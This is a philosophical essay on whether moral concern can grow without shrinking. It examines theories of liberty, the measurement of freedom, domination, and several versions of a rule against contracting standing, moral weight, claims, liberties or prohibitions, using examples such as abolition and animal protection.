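Many people support property rights because these rights leave them free to run their own lives. Zwolinski points out that this reasoning is circular if we define freedom, as Nozick does, as the ability to do what we have a right to do. Bader shows that an egalitarian can also define liberty by the rights that his own theory gives people, and then a state that stops fans from paying Wilt Chamberlain takes away none of their liberty.

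An inquisitor who thinks that heretics have no right to preach can conclude that silencing them takes away none of their liberty. An abolitionist can say the same about stopping slaveholders from holding slaves. The abolitionist is right and the inquisitor is wrong, but we have to argue about slavery and heresy to establish that, and a moralised definition of liberty can't help until we have done so. Kramer endorses a similar complaint that the philosopher Ian Carter made about Dworkin. Dworkin held that a tax invades liberty if and only if it is unjust. Carter objected that this makes liberty depend entirely on justice, with no distinct value of its own.

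The moralised definition therefore blocks the third step for practices like slavery, but only for someone who already knows they are wrong. Someone testing whether a new prohibition is an improvement can't use the definition as evidence.

The descriptive definition doesn't distinguish the abolitionist from the inquisitor either, since under it both take away someone's liberty. But it does let people who disagree about heresy agree on what the heretic has lost, and then argue about whether the loss was justified. Zwolinski wants to keep these questions separate in his own political theory. He says that if private property really did force workers into jobs where a boss controlled their bathroom breaks and their political speech outside work, he would count that strongly against private property. If he defined liberty by property rights, he could never discover that private property had reduced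 workers' liberty in this way.

The descriptive definition counts losses that nobody cares about. Bentham counted every restraint as something bad, partly on the ground that restraints tend to be followed by a feeling of pain. But most people feel no pain from the law against murder, because they never wanted to murder anyone. If the third step means only that they have lost an option they never wanted, it is true but gives nobody a reason to worry about the growth of moral concern. The slaveholder lost much more, since he lost income, standing and power over other people. But the size of his loss is not in itself a reason to have spared him, and the argument needs the fourth step to supply one.

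Bader suggests that the two definitions suit different purposes. If liberty matters because opportunities are good to have, then governments should promote it, and a descriptive definition is the right one for measuring how well they do. If it matters because people wrong one another by interfering, then we should respect it. Suppose a man can't walk, and his neighbour puts up an obstacle on the man's land without permission. The man can still do everything he could do before, but his neighbour has wronged him, and a moralised definition explains why. The six-step argument works only if liberty both shrinks with every prohibition, which fits the descriptive definition, and is owed to each person, which fits the moralised one much better.

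### Laws that do not dominate

Neither side in this dispute makes much of one condition in Locke's definition of freedom, "not to be subject to the arbitrary will of another". The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory on the same idea in *Republicanism* (1997). He argued that a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still not free, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill. Berlin's definition does not easily explain why the slave is unfree, since nobody is obstructing him. Pettit called the slave's situation domination and defined freedom as its absence.

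Interference without domination is also possible. If lawmakers have to follow the interests and opinions of the people who live under their laws, the laws aren't arbitrary and don't make anyone unfree. Pettit compared such laws to natural obstacles, which reduce what a free person can do without putting him in anyone's power. The 1833 Act fits this description reasonably well for the slaveholders. Their allies in Parliament helped to get them compensation, while the people they had enslaved had no vote and no say in the apprenticeship scheme.

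A harder test is a prohibition that a majority imposes on a minority. In 2009 about 57 per cent of Swiss voters approved a constitutional ban on new minarets. Muslims made up roughly a twentieth of the population, and many couldn't vote because they were foreigners. Pettit agrees that a majority can dominate people as a king can, so he thinks minorities need courts and other bodies where they can contest laws, as well as elections. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he proposed that people on the losing side should be able to see an unwelcome decision as tough luck and not as the work of an alien will. Swiss Muslims could hardly see the ban as tough luck, since it applied only to their religion's buildings.

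But a slaveholder might say something similar about abolition, which also applied to one group's property. Pettit can answer that lawmakers need to follow only interests that people could openly put forward as one another's equals, and nobody can put forward an interest in owning his equals. This answers the slaveholder well, but it depends on a judgment about which interests are legitimate, so Pettit's theory starts to look like a moralised one. He resisted this, holding that whether people control the power that governs them is a matter of fact. If so, a minority might have its full share of control, lose a fair contest over some harmless custom, and be no less free after the ban than before, though most of its members would probably find this hard to believe.

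Having a fair judge also involves a loss. In *Liberty, Equality, Authority*, Owens (2026) considers two neighbours who disagree about a boundary and take the matter to an adjudicator. If she decides correctly, the loser has to keep off land he was never entitled to. But both neighbours are now bound to accept her decision even if they know it is wrong. They have given up the right to act on their knowledge of what they owe or are owed, and Owens reserves the word "liberty" for this right. A legal prohibition that needs a judge to apply it therefore takes some of this liberty from everyone. The winner loses as much of it as the loser, so this kind of loss doesn't support the claim that one party gains at another's expense.

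Pettit's theory is also less useful when the prohibition comes from public opinion. When neighbours start to shun somebody for what he does, he cannot contest it in court, and no lawmaker has to follow his interests. Much of the growth of moral concern has happened in this way, and the theory provides no general assurance that it left the people condemned free from domination.

### Traffic lights and worship

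The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought Hobbes and Bentham were wrong to treat all restrictions alike. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), he compared a new traffic light near his home with a law that forbids people to worship as they believe they should. Both stop people from doing what they want, but nobody in a serious political argument would call the traffic light a loss of freedom.

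Taylor then compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. Most people in Britain didn't worship in public, but many stopped at red lights every day. If freedom depends on how many acts a government restricts, someone could argue that Albania was the freer country. Taylor called this a "diabolical" defence of Albania and thought it showed that we can't measure freedom without asking which purposes matter to people.

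Dworkin had used a similar pair of examples in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), a law against political speech and a law against driving uptown on Lexington Avenue in New York. He concluded that there is no single commodity called liberty that the two laws take away in different amounts. Kramer objects that philosophers have since done much work on measuring freedom, and that Dworkin considers only what laws take away, not what they protect. Zwolinski, in *Conceptual Claims Aren't Moral Claims*, keeps the descriptive definition of freedom as the absence of interference by others but, like Taylor, denies that all freedom matters equally.

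Ranking liberties makes the third step less trivial. Ending a permission would reduce a person's liberty in proportion to how much the permission mattered, so a ban on worship would take away much of a believer's liberty, while a ban on murder would take away almost none of most people's. The difficulty is deciding whose ranking to use.

If each person ranks his own liberties, some people lose a lot of liberty when the law stops them from harming others. A planter's income and place in society might have depended on slavery. A man who believes God has called him to stamp out heresy loses his most important purpose when his country adopts religious toleration. If we rank liberties by what is really worth doing, we may give these men's purposes no weight. Taylor allows for something like this, since he thinks people can be mistaken about which of their own purposes matter most. But then we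 need to know what is worth doing before we can say how much liberty anyone has lost, and the moralised view's main difficulty returns.

On the second kind of ranking, the third step sometimes fails, because some prohibitions take away nothing that counts. On the first kind, it holds much more often, and the losses can be severe. But those losses show a loss of concern for the planter only if caring about him includes caring about his wish to own people, in proportion to how strong that wish is.

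## Whether a prohibition can leave people with more liberty overall

Even if abolition took liberty from slave-owners, it gave liberty to the people they had enslaved, who greatly outnumbered them, so perhaps people overall became freer. Zwolinski considers this reply in *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*. Abolition in the United States freed about 12 per cent of the population, which would clearly have increased total freedom if nobody else's freedom had changed. But slave-owners became less free, so anyone who says that the total rose has to subtract their loss from the gain of the people freed, and it isn't obvious how to measure either.

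### Hindering a hindrance

Immanuel Kant defended coercion without adding up the liberty gained and lost. In *General Definitions, and Divisions*, part of the introduction to his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he reasoned that resisting whatever hinders an effect helps to bring the effect about. Coercion hinders freedom, which normally counts against it. But a wrongful act also hinders freedom, so forcibly stopping one is a "hindering of a hindrance of freedom" and is consistent with freedom. Kant inferred, in the passage that *Immanuel Kant’s Theory of Justice* discusses, that a right always comes with authority to coerce anyone who violates it.

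Lincoln's wolf can't use this argument to justify restraining the shepherd who keeps him from the sheep, because Kant meant freedom "according to universal laws". Guyer (2024), in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, explains this as a condition in which each person is as free to set his own ends as is consistent with everyone else's freedom to do the same. Everyone can be free from slavery at the same time, but a slaveholder can have his freedom only if the people he holds do not have the same freedom.

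This is a good argument that abolition was consistent with equal freedom, but it doesn't show that there was more freedom afterwards. Kant didn't need to show that. Freedom as he understood it, like moralised liberty, never included wrongful acts, so preventing them doesn't reduce it. A reader who agrees with Bentham that the liberty of doing evil is still liberty can accept Kant's conclusion and still ask whether abolition increased total liberty.

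The argument also applies to fewer laws than it might seem to. A curfew keeps burglars at home, but it keeps everyone else home too, and most of them were not going to hinder anyone.

### Steiner's law of conservation

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner, whose *Individual Liberty* appeared in 1975, thinks the total amount of liberty can't change. He defines a person as unfree to do something if and only if somebody else makes it physically impossible. Every particular act happens at some time and place and uses certain things. *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) gives his next step, which is that a person is free to perform the act if he possesses those things, or would if he tried, in which case nobody else can possess them. If Ann is free to sit in the armchair from eight to nine this evening, Ben is not free to sit there then. If she gives it up to him, he gains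 exactly the liberty she loses.

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Steiner concluded that there is "no such thing as an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty", and called this the Law of Conservation of Liberty. The quotation is taken from a review reproduced as Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Comments on Hillel Steiner’s Essay on Rights* (1996).

Technology seems to be a counterexample, since nobody in classical Athens could go to the refrigerator for a can of beer. Steiner answered that modern people are also unfree to fetch many cans, such as those in a cranky neighbour's refrigerator. As the reviewer understands him, each can a householder puts in his own refrigerator gives him a freedom and his neighbours a matching unfreedom.

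If Steiner is right, a prohibition can neither increase nor reduce the total amount of liberty. Abolition moved control of people's bodies from the planters to the people themselves. The reviewer points out that nobody can then use the familiar excuse that invading somebody's liberty will increase the total. Only the distribution of liberty is left to argue about, and Steiner thinks that everyone has a right to equal freedom, so he can easily condemn slavery. But his theory also suits the six-step argument very well, because the wolf loses exactly as much liberty as the sheep gains.

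The reviewer doubts that two people can never have the same freedom at once. Steiner's example was the 1990 men's singles at Wimbledon, which Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to enter but could not both have been free to win. The reviewer argues that, although they could not both have conceded a match against each other, each was free to concede if neither intended to and neither was stopping the other from doing so. Similarly, Ann and Ben may both be free to take an armchair that neither is about to sit in.

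Freedoms of this kind are real but hard to add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes G. A. Cohen's case of workers who can escape their class by starting a business. Each worker may be free to do so, but only because most of the others won't manage it. Adding up these individual freedoms would therefore give a figure far larger than the number of workers who could leave.

### Measuring overall freedom

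Ian Carter, who studied with Steiner, thinks that a group's total freedom can rise and fall. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter and Costella (2021) discuss how it depends on how people understand property rights, how scarce things are, and how far people tend to cooperate and to use things up. Suppose fifty people can cross a village green on most days without getting in one another's way. If one of them fences it, he gains little, since he could already cross it, and the other forty-nine lose the freedom to do so. A rule against fences would restore more freedom than it removed. Steiner could reply that two villagers can't stand on the same spot at once, but that hardly matters on a large green.

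Carter also offers an explanation for why Steiner kept his law. If equality is the only principle for distributing freedom and the total can change, then a society where everyone has equally little freedom is perfectly just. To object to it, Steiner would have to say that more freedom is better than less, but he wanted a theory of justice that made no claims about what is good for people. If the total is fixed, this problem doesn't arise. Carter accepts that freedom is good and adds a second principle, that everyone should have a certain level of it.

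Kramer has gone furthest in trying to say what the total is. The University of Cambridge's page *Professor Matthew Kramer* describes the main aim of his book *The Quality of Freedom* as showing that we can measure both each person's overall freedom and the aggregate freedom of a society. In a later lecture, Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, distinguishes three conditions:

- A person is *free* to do whatever he is able to do.
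- He is *unfree* to do something if he would be able to do it but for what other people do, or are disposed to do.
- He is *merely unable* to do something if nature is what stops him. Kramer can't run a mile in under three minutes, but nobody is preventing him.

Kramer needs the third category because he measures overall freedom as a fraction. Much simplified, it is a person's freedoms divided by the sum of his freedoms and unfreedoms. Natural inabilities are endless, since a person who can't fly round the Milky Way once also can't do it twice or three times. If Kramer counted these as unfreedoms rather than putting them in the third category, the denominator would be infinite. He also counts combinations of options instead of single options. A servant may be able to contradict his master and able to keep his job, but if he can't do both, counting these as two separate freedoms would overstate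 how free he is.

Carter and Kramer disagree about whether important freedoms should count for more. Garnett notes that both begin with the range of bodily movements open to a person. Kramer then multiplies this range by how much particular freedoms matter. Carter refuses to, because he thinks that freedom has a value beyond that of the specific things people are free to do, and that a measure mixing the two hides how much freedom there is.

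Steiner found a problem with weighting freedoms by value. Suppose Blue is free to do A, worth +10, and B, worth +8, but unfree to do C, worth −9. Her freedom adds up to 18. Lifting the restraint on C reduces the total to 9, so gaining a freedom makes her less free. The reviewer answers that this confuses the value of doing something with the value of having the option. Jumping out of a third-floor window is very bad, but being free to jump is merely worthless and should count as about zero.

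If someone scored a planter's freedom to whip people at −9, a ban on whipping would make the planter freer. This repeats the moralised definition of liberty in numerical form. If the freedom to whip were scored at zero, the ban would remove it without making him any freer.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that A and B have ten options each, and that one of A's is to attack B. If A may attack, he blocks each of B's options with a probability of 0.3, so B can expect to have seven. An effective ban removes one of A's options and makes all ten of B's secure. The table also includes a milder A, who blocks each option with a probability of only 0.05. Carter and Kramer would both accept using probabilities here, since they think a person's freedom depends partly on how likely others are to stop him if he tries to act.

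| | A's options | B's expected options | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks allowed, probability 0.3 | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Attacks allowed, probability 0.05 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Attacks effectively banned | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The ban raises the total by two options if A is dangerous and lowers it by half an option if he is fairly harmless. It leaves the total unchanged at a probability of 0.1, when A deprives B of one option on average. The number of people at risk also matters. If the mild A can attack four people like B, he deprives them of two options altogether, and a ban would again raise the total. We therefore can't tell from the idea of a prohibition alone whether it adds to liberty or takes some away.

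The rise from 17 to 19 is also a weaker answer to the six-step argument than it seems, because A still goes from ten options to nine. The argument's fifth step is that more concern for one party means less for *another*. Someone who accepts the argument can agree that the total went up and still insist that concern for A went down.

If B can also attack A, with the same probability of 0.3, each of them can expect seven options before the ban and has nine after it. Each loses a permission but has more liberty overall, so the third step is false of both of them if it is about a person's overall liberty. Most people are in roughly this position with the law against murder. The planter wasn't in this position with abolition, which increased total liberty but reduced his own, because he had been in no danger of becoming a slave.

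### Larger by what measure

As with the flatmates' drumming, the totals depend on how finely we divide up acts. If we list punching, clubbing and stoning separately, A starts with twelve options and the ban takes away three. With the dangerous A, the total is 19 with or without the ban. If he learns to use a catapult, the total without the ban rises to 20, so the ban now reduces liberty. We could divide up B's options in the same way and get the opposite result.

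The economist Robert Sugden concluded from difficulties of this kind that nobody can measure freedom, because there is no neutral way to measure action. Carter replies that the reasons for choosing a measure can be ethical even if the measure contains no judgments about which acts are good. Someone who measures acts by the physical space and time they take up needn't decide whether gardening is better than stoning people. This seems right, but the two sides in a dispute would first have to agree on a measure, and each might well prefer one that made its own losses look large.

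In 1973 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a more damaging objection, to John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had proposed that each person should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with a similar liberty for others, and that a society may restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Hart answered that protecting one person's liberty usually restricts another's, and that it rarely makes sense to call one of the alternatives "more extensive".

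Rawls had used the example of rules of debate, which stop people from speaking whenever they like. Hart thought that such rules secure the liberty to take part in a discussion, which any rational person would value more than the liberty to interrupt. He didn't think this made it a greater liberty. The same is probably true of the ban on A attacking B. Its supporters think that B's walk home matters more than A's wish to attack him, and few would change their minds if the total came to 16.

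In *The Most Extensive Liberty* (1980), Onora O'Neill argued that the phrase in her title doesn't pick out any single set of liberties. One set is clearly larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more. But suppose that in one village everyone may walk across anyone's land, while in another everyone may keep strangers off their own. Neither set of liberties contains the other, and nobody can combine them, because the liberty to exclude people takes away their liberty to cross. Each village might be unable to add a liberty without giving up another, so the villagers would need some other reason to prefer one arrangement.

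Rawls later gave up the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia groups him with Dworkin among those who think freedom isn't valuable as such, and that talk of maximal or equal freedom is really about a list of specific liberties people chose for other reasons.

These objections don't rule out every comparison. Only a very strange way of counting would make the planters' losses from abolition larger than the gains of the people they had enslaved. But with many prohibitions, the losses and gains are much closer in size. The smoker's family could count his loss as one option, or as one for every room and every hour of the evening, and could count what clean air allows the children to do in either way too. Anyone who holds that liberty may grow but never shrink has to apply that rule to the family's ban as well as to abolition. Two people could sincerely follow the rule and both count correctly, yet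 disagree about whether it allows the ban.

### Beneficiaries who cannot use options

B gains from the ban because he has options it can protect. Some of the beings that people now want to protect have few options or none. An embryo can't walk or speak, but nobody is preventing it from doing so, and on Kramer's scheme these are therefore mere inabilities. A law against destroying embryos gives the embryos no options now. If the law takes options from pregnant women and their doctors, it reduces the total of present liberty, whether or not it is a good law on other grounds.

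A supporter of the law could count future options instead, since destroying an embryo prevents everything the later person would have done. He would have to assume that the embryo and the later person are the same individual, which some philosophers deny. He would also have to count what the women might lose over the same decades.

A sow in a crate too narrow to turn round in is physically able to turn, but the people who built the crate have stopped her. If her movements count as liberty, a ban on such crates gives her a good deal of it and takes one way of housing pigs away from farmers. Carter and Kramer define freedom for persons, but nothing in the idea of an unobstructed bodily movement excludes a pig. Kant's argument concerns only persons who can set their own ends, so on his account the crate hinders nobody's freedom. Even if sows' liberty counts, the total might fall if farmers kept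 fewer of them because of the ban, although each remaining sow would have more room.

For other animals, protection has little to do with freedom of movement. The British law of 1822 stopped carters from flogging their horses, but a horse that pulls a cart all day has about as many options whether or not it is flogged. The law therefore probably reduced liberty slightly overall, but hardly anyone would consider that a reason to repeal it.

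A prohibition can therefore increase liberty overall, but only if it protects someone who has liberty to lose from a serious enough danger. Bans on assault and slavery meet this condition, and a ban on the crate may too. Hart thought Rawls's rule was too strong because people often have good reasons to restrict liberty other than increasing it, and the horse's pain is one of them. Someone who wants to protect horses or embryos will usually have to argue from their capacity to suffer or the value of their lives, and accept that other people will have less liberty as a result.

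## What "expand but never contract" could mean, and which versions are consistent

When Parliament protected horses in 1822, carters lost a permission. Someone who believes that moral concern may grow but never shrink has to say whether the carters' loss breaks his rule, and the answer depends on what he wants to keep from shrinking. There are at least five possibilities:

- *The standing rule:* no being that has moral standing ever loses it.
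- *The weight rule:* no being's moral weight ever falls.
- *The claims rule:* nobody ever loses a claim.
- *The claims-and-liberties rule:* nobody ever loses either a claim or a bare liberty.
- *The prohibitions rule:* nobody ever repeals a prohibition.

According to the six-step argument, a rule against contraction forbids every expansion. This is true of the claims-and-liberties rule, and of the weight rule if weight means a share of a fixed total. The other versions avoid this contradiction, but two of them would have forbidden the abolition of slavery.

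### Standing

The standing rule requires the set of beings with standing today, *S*, to be contained in tomorrow's set, *S′* (*S* ⊆ *S′*). A set can gain members without losing any, so the rule is consistent. For example, the carter keeps his standing when his horse gains it.

The rule is easy to follow because it doesn't limit what anyone may do to a being with standing. A farmer can accept that hens count for their own sake, give their interests a thousandth of the weight of his own, and keep them in cages as before. The forum post *The moral circle is not a circle* argues that factory farming probably didn't shrink the Western moral circle, because farmed animals were already well outside it. If so, people came to do far more harm to animals without breaking the rule.

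The rule also forbids some changes that few people regret. Gwern's main example of a narrowing circle is the disappearance of the gods. If the citizens of a city used to sacrifice to Zeus and no longer believe in him, their circle has lost a member, so the standing rule, read literally, forbids them to become atheists. An exemption for beings that turn out not to exist would permit this change, but the rule would still forbid believers to give their god less than their ancestors did. *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)* notes that many people who call themselves religious make little effort to keep their faith.

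The exemption is also dangerous, because people who shut a being out tend to say that it has no soul, reason or feelings. If a factual mistake is enough to justify a removal, they will say that they are correcting one. Buchanan and Powell point out that an unjust society even produces evidence for such beliefs. Where women or people of colour can get only the most basic schooling and menial work, they have little chance to show what they can do, and everyday experience then seems to confirm that they can't do much.

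Gwern's other main example is the dead, who did exist. Heirs and lawyers now break up charitable trusts that dead people created, and few of us can name our great-grandparents. Whether the dead have lost their standing depends on whether they still have interests, and we can't settle that from the rule.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, thinks that most contractions of the circle make sense. He once spent a weekend with a group in a former church in a German wine village, and he doubts that the building gave people as much fun in all the centuries when they held it sacred. He also thinks that making New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 was a fitting way to recognise its importance to the local Māori, but that a river isn't a person and the country could have protected it by other means. If a rule against contraction covered legal persons, New Zealand could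 never revoke the river's status.

According to Sauer, people rarely withdraw moral status without good reason. This is hard to believe of the Tutsis, the Rohingya and the Uighurs. A comment on *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)* lists them as peoples whose situation may have quickly become very bad after a long period of relative peace. Sauer replies that dehumanisation usually presents its victims as vicious or disgusting enemies, not as morally neutral. Ruiz (2026), in *My first paper is out!*, describes something similar as negative moral weight, and gives the examples of insect plagues and enemy combatants, whose destruction people have sometimes thought positively good.

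But if a man's neighbours would celebrate his death, he doesn't matter to them for his own sake, so it seems more accurate to say he has lost his standing. On Sauer's description, a government could persecute a minority without breaking the standing rule.

### Weight

Ruiz pictures Peter Singer's view as a cylinder, because comparable interests get equal weight whoever has them. He pictures the philosopher Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view, which he thinks most ordinary people share, as a cone. On that view everyone may count, but weight declines from a person's own family to strangers and animals.

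Suppose a woman gives her family's interests a weight of 1, strangers' interests 0.5 and pigs' interests 0.1. Singer then persuades her to raise strangers' and pigs' interests to 1, while her family's stay at 1. No one's interests have lost weight, so the weight rule is consistent. The fifth step of the argument, that more concern for one party means less for another, is therefore false if concern means weight of this kind.

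The rule needs a fixed unit, though, because decisions depend on how the weights compare. Suppose a legislature gives men and women a weight of 1 each, then raises men to 10 and women to 2. Neither number has gone down, but a woman's interests now count for a fifth as much as a man's. To prevent this, a defender of the rule could set a maximum of 1, which stands for full and equal consideration. A being's weight could then rise to 1 but never fall.

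This makes the rule more useful but raises the question of people who used to count for more than 1. The Weimar constitution of 1919 ended the titles and privileges of the German nobility, which Sauer counts as a proper contraction. The nobles could have kept their privileges only if everyone else had received them too, and some privileges, such as taking precedence over others, can't belong to everyone. A sensible version of the rule would therefore let weights above the maximum fall, though applying it requires judging what equal consideration is.

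If weight means a share of a fixed total, one member's share can't grow unless another's shrinks, so a rule against shrinking shares forbids every change in shares. For example, four beings with equal shares have 1/4 each, and when a fifth joins them on equal terms, each has 1/5. Even if the shares are unequal, a newcomer who gets any share *s* greater than zero leaves the other four with 1 − *s* between them instead of 1, so at least one of them has less than before.

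Shares are the right measure for some things. If a charity divides £1,000 equally among four villages, each gets £250, but if it adds a fifth village, each gets only £200. The first four villages are worse off, but the charity needn't care about them any less. Whether moral concern is limited like the £1,000 is partly a question for psychologists.

In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) asked 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among sixteen groups, from their immediate family to all things in existence. The instructions compared the units to a currency that people spend on being helpful, charitable and empathetic. The more conservative people were, the more units they gave to humans. The correlation was 0.32 when they described their daily lives and 0.26 when they described the ideal. But because the total was fixed, anyone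 who gave more to animals had to give less to something else. The researchers called this constraint artificial, although they cited evidence that people distribute empathy in this way.

They then ran a similar study in which 263 people could hand out as many units as they liked. The totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³. Conservatives again gave humans a larger share of their units, but the correlation was weaker, at 0.14. Political views did not correlate significantly with the total people gave, or with the amount they gave to either humans or non-humans.

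The political difference in how people distribute concern therefore doesn't depend on a fixed total. But the study is poor evidence that concern is unlimited, since typing a long number takes no effort. Because the totals vary so widely, a few enormous answers can also outweigh all the others in a correlation. Using proportions avoids that problem, but they always add up to one, so they reintroduce the fixed total. Neither study followed people over time to see whether growing concern for one group came with less concern for another.

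Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017) review more direct evidence in *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle*. They think everyone feels both a pull towards family and community and a push towards wider concern, and they ask whether one must grow at the other's expense. Some experiments suggest that it must. Close social connection can make people more willing to dehumanise outsiders. Reminding people of caring for their own group makes them think worse of another group when that group seems threatening. The hormone oxytocin increases both cooperation within a group and defensive aggression towards outsiders.

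Defenders of empathy such as the psychologist Jamil Zaki argue instead that it isn't strictly limited like time and money, because how much people feel depends on their motivation. If so, love for those close by might even help concern to spread. Edmund Burke thought so in 1790, when he called attachment to "the little platoon" the first link in a series that leads to love of mankind. Graham and colleagues leave the question open for further research.

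Much of the evidence for rivalry comes from groups that feel threatened by each other, where loyalty to one side easily turns into hostility to the other. This evidence gives little reason to think that a father who starts to care about hens will care less about his children. It is also mostly about feelings and behaviour, while moral weight is about how much someone's interests ought to count. A tax inspector can give two strangers' interests equal weight without feeling warmly towards either. So a limit on empathy would make the moral circle harder to expand in practice, but it wouldn't mean that one being's moral weight has to fall whenever another's rises.

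### Claims

The claims rule comes closest to what many people mean when they say that protections should never go backwards, and American lawyers have debated a constitutional rule of this sort. It needs an exception for people who choose to give up a claim, since otherwise nobody could sell a bicycle. The rule allows a society to create new claims even though each one takes a liberty from somebody, because it doesn't protect liberties. For example, it would allow horses to gain a claim against flogging, even though carters would lose the liberty to flog them.

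The rule would also have protected slavery, because Parliament took away slaveholders' legal claim to other people's services without the slaveholders' consent. A defender can restrict the rule to claims that people are morally entitled to, but then, as with liberties, he has to know which claims those are before he can apply it.

Even when every claim on the list is a good one, the rule can produce conflicts as the list grows. Claims are compossible if people can honour all of them together. Claims that require others to refrain from something are usually compossible, because a person can honour any number of them by doing nothing, but those that require someone to act are more likely to conflict with each other or with a claim that he refrain.

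Suppose a village congregation wants a claim that the sexton ring the church bell at noon, and a nurse who works nights wants a claim that he not ring it while she is asleep. The village could recognise either claim, but the sexton can't honour both. If the congregation asks first and the village agrees, the claims rule prevents the village from ever withdrawing that claim, so the nurse can't have hers. In an otherwise identical village, the nurse happens to ask first, and the bell is never rung at noon again. Both villages have followed the rule without considering whether sleep matters more than the bell.

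More generally, let *C* be the set of claims a society already recognises, and let *p* and *q* be two further claims, each compossible with everything in *C* but not with the other. Under the claims rule, the society ends up with *C* and whichever of *p* and *q* it considers first. Without the rule, the order needn't matter, because the society could compare the two claims when the second came up and keep the better one.

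Conflicts also become more likely as claims accumulate. Ten claims form 45 pairs that might conflict, and a hundred form 4,950. Three or more claims can conflict even when no two of them do. If three people each have a claim to see a doctor in the same hour, and she can see only two, she can honour any two of the claims but not all three.

This is a serious objection to the claims rule, because the people whose claims a society recognises first are often those with property, votes or lawyers. Masters had enforceable claims long before their servants had many, and husbands long before their wives. A rule that favours early claims would often have protected such people from those whose claims were recognised later, although people usually want a ratchet in order to protect the latecomers.

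A defender could let conflicting claims stand. The congregation and the nurse would both keep their claims, and whatever the sexton did, he would owe somebody an apology or perhaps compensation. Some philosophers think people can be in this position, so the view isn't absurd. But it makes the claims rule much less reassuring, because the bell might still wake the nurse every day even though nobody could take her claim away.

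### Codes that only grow

Legal theorists have studied a similar problem in legal codes. In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) explain that a legislature can remove a rule without mentioning it by passing a new rule that is inconsistent with it, which lawyers call implicit derogation. A parliament that never expressly repeals a law can therefore still remove old laws by adding new ones.

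Lawyers have three maxims for deciding which of two conflicting rules to follow. A rule from a higher authority defeats one from a lower authority, a later rule defeats an earlier one, and a specific rule defeats a general one. Date and specificity can favour different rules. In an example from Maranhão and colleagues, a new law lets companies that operate federal roads use the roadsides commercially, while an older law lets electricity companies run their lines there. If the road company wants to charge the electricity company for the space, it can argue that its law is newer. The electricity company can reply that its law is more specific, though the road company may dispute that.

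Sometimes it isn't even clear which older rule a new one removes. Suppose the law says that Brasília is the capital of Brazil and that the federal administration must be in the capital. The legislature then requires the administration to be in Rio de Janeiro. Neither of the older rules contradicts the new one by itself, but together they do. At least one of the older rules can no longer hold, and logic doesn't determine which.

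In *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981), the Argentine legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson showed that a suitable ranking of the rules in a code can settle which rule to drop when a repeal leaves several possibilities open. A ranking can also resolve contradictions within a code, so people could still work out what to do under a code that kept every rule it had ever had.

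However, a rule that loses every conflict may have no effect. If newer rules rank higher, an old protection can stay on the statute book without protecting anyone. If older rules rank higher, the old protection is safe, but a new one that conflicts with it has no effect from the start. Moreso (2013), in *Consistencia mediante jerarquía*, argues that when higher norms defeat lower ones, a legal system must be consistent if its highest norms are, because no lower norm that contradicts them can join the system. The claims rule works in much the same way, except that it ranks claims by age.

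Protections can also shrink when nobody adds or repeals a law. In 2014 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice decided that WhatsApp messages on a seized phone counted as written communication, so the police needed an interception order to read them. In 2016 the same court decided that such messages were stored data, which the police may read with an ordinary search order. Phone owners lost a claim because the judges changed how they classified messages. A rule that claims may never contract would therefore have to cover the definitions of words as well as the text of laws, and judges could never correct a definition that protected too much.

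### Claims and liberties together

The sixth step of the argument is correct about the claims-and-liberties rule. Take a set of relations like the twelve among the three flatmates. Let *C* be the set of relations that are claims today and *L* the set that are liberties, and let *C′* and *L′* be the same sets tomorrow. Then:

- Every relation is in either *C* or *L*, and none is in both. The same is true of *C′* and *L′*.
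- The rule requires that *C* ⊆ *C′* and *L* ⊆ *L′*.
- Any relation in *C* is therefore also in *C′*, so every claim remains a claim.
- Any relation in *L* is also in *L′*, so it can't be in *C′*, and every liberty remains a liberty.
- Therefore *C′* = *C* and *L′* = *L*, and nothing has changed.

Under this rule, Ben couldn't promise to stop drumming at night, because he would lose a liberty, and Cara couldn't release him from such a promise, because she would lose a claim. An exception for people who consent to the loss would make promises possible again, but it wouldn't allow abolition or a ban on assault, since slaveholders and attackers don't usually consent.

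The proof assumes that the people and acts stay the same. If Dan moves into the flat, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 relations, so 12 are new. The flatmates may settle these however they like on the day he arrives, but can never change them afterwards. Similarly, a society under this rule could protect a newborn child in any way it chose, but it would have to choose at once.

Before 1822 the carter owed his horse no duty, so perhaps he had a liberty, as against the horse, to flog it, which the rule forbids anyone to take away. But we don't usually say that people have liberties as against stones. If a being outside the moral circle likewise can't be a party to any of these relations, then admitting the horse to the circle would create new relations without changing any old ones, and the rule would allow it as an expansion.

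This probably won't satisfy anyone who wanted to protect the carter's liberty. He used to have no duty of any kind to spare the horse, and now he has one. If the rule protects permissions in that wider sense, it forbids the change.

The fourth step of the argument, that respect for a person's liberty is part of concern for him, seems to lead people to include liberties in the rule. But they can accept that step without accepting a rule that includes them. Feeding a child is part of caring for him, but a father who stops his son from eating a third bowl of ice cream doesn't care about him any less. The fifth step follows only if every loss of liberty is also a loss of concern, and the fourth step doesn't imply that.

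### Prohibitions

The prohibitions rule is consistent for the same reason that most negative claims can be satisfied together. People can usually obey by doing nothing, no matter how many acts their society forbids. Conflicts arise if the society also forbids inaction, for example by making it an offence not to help someone who is drowning.

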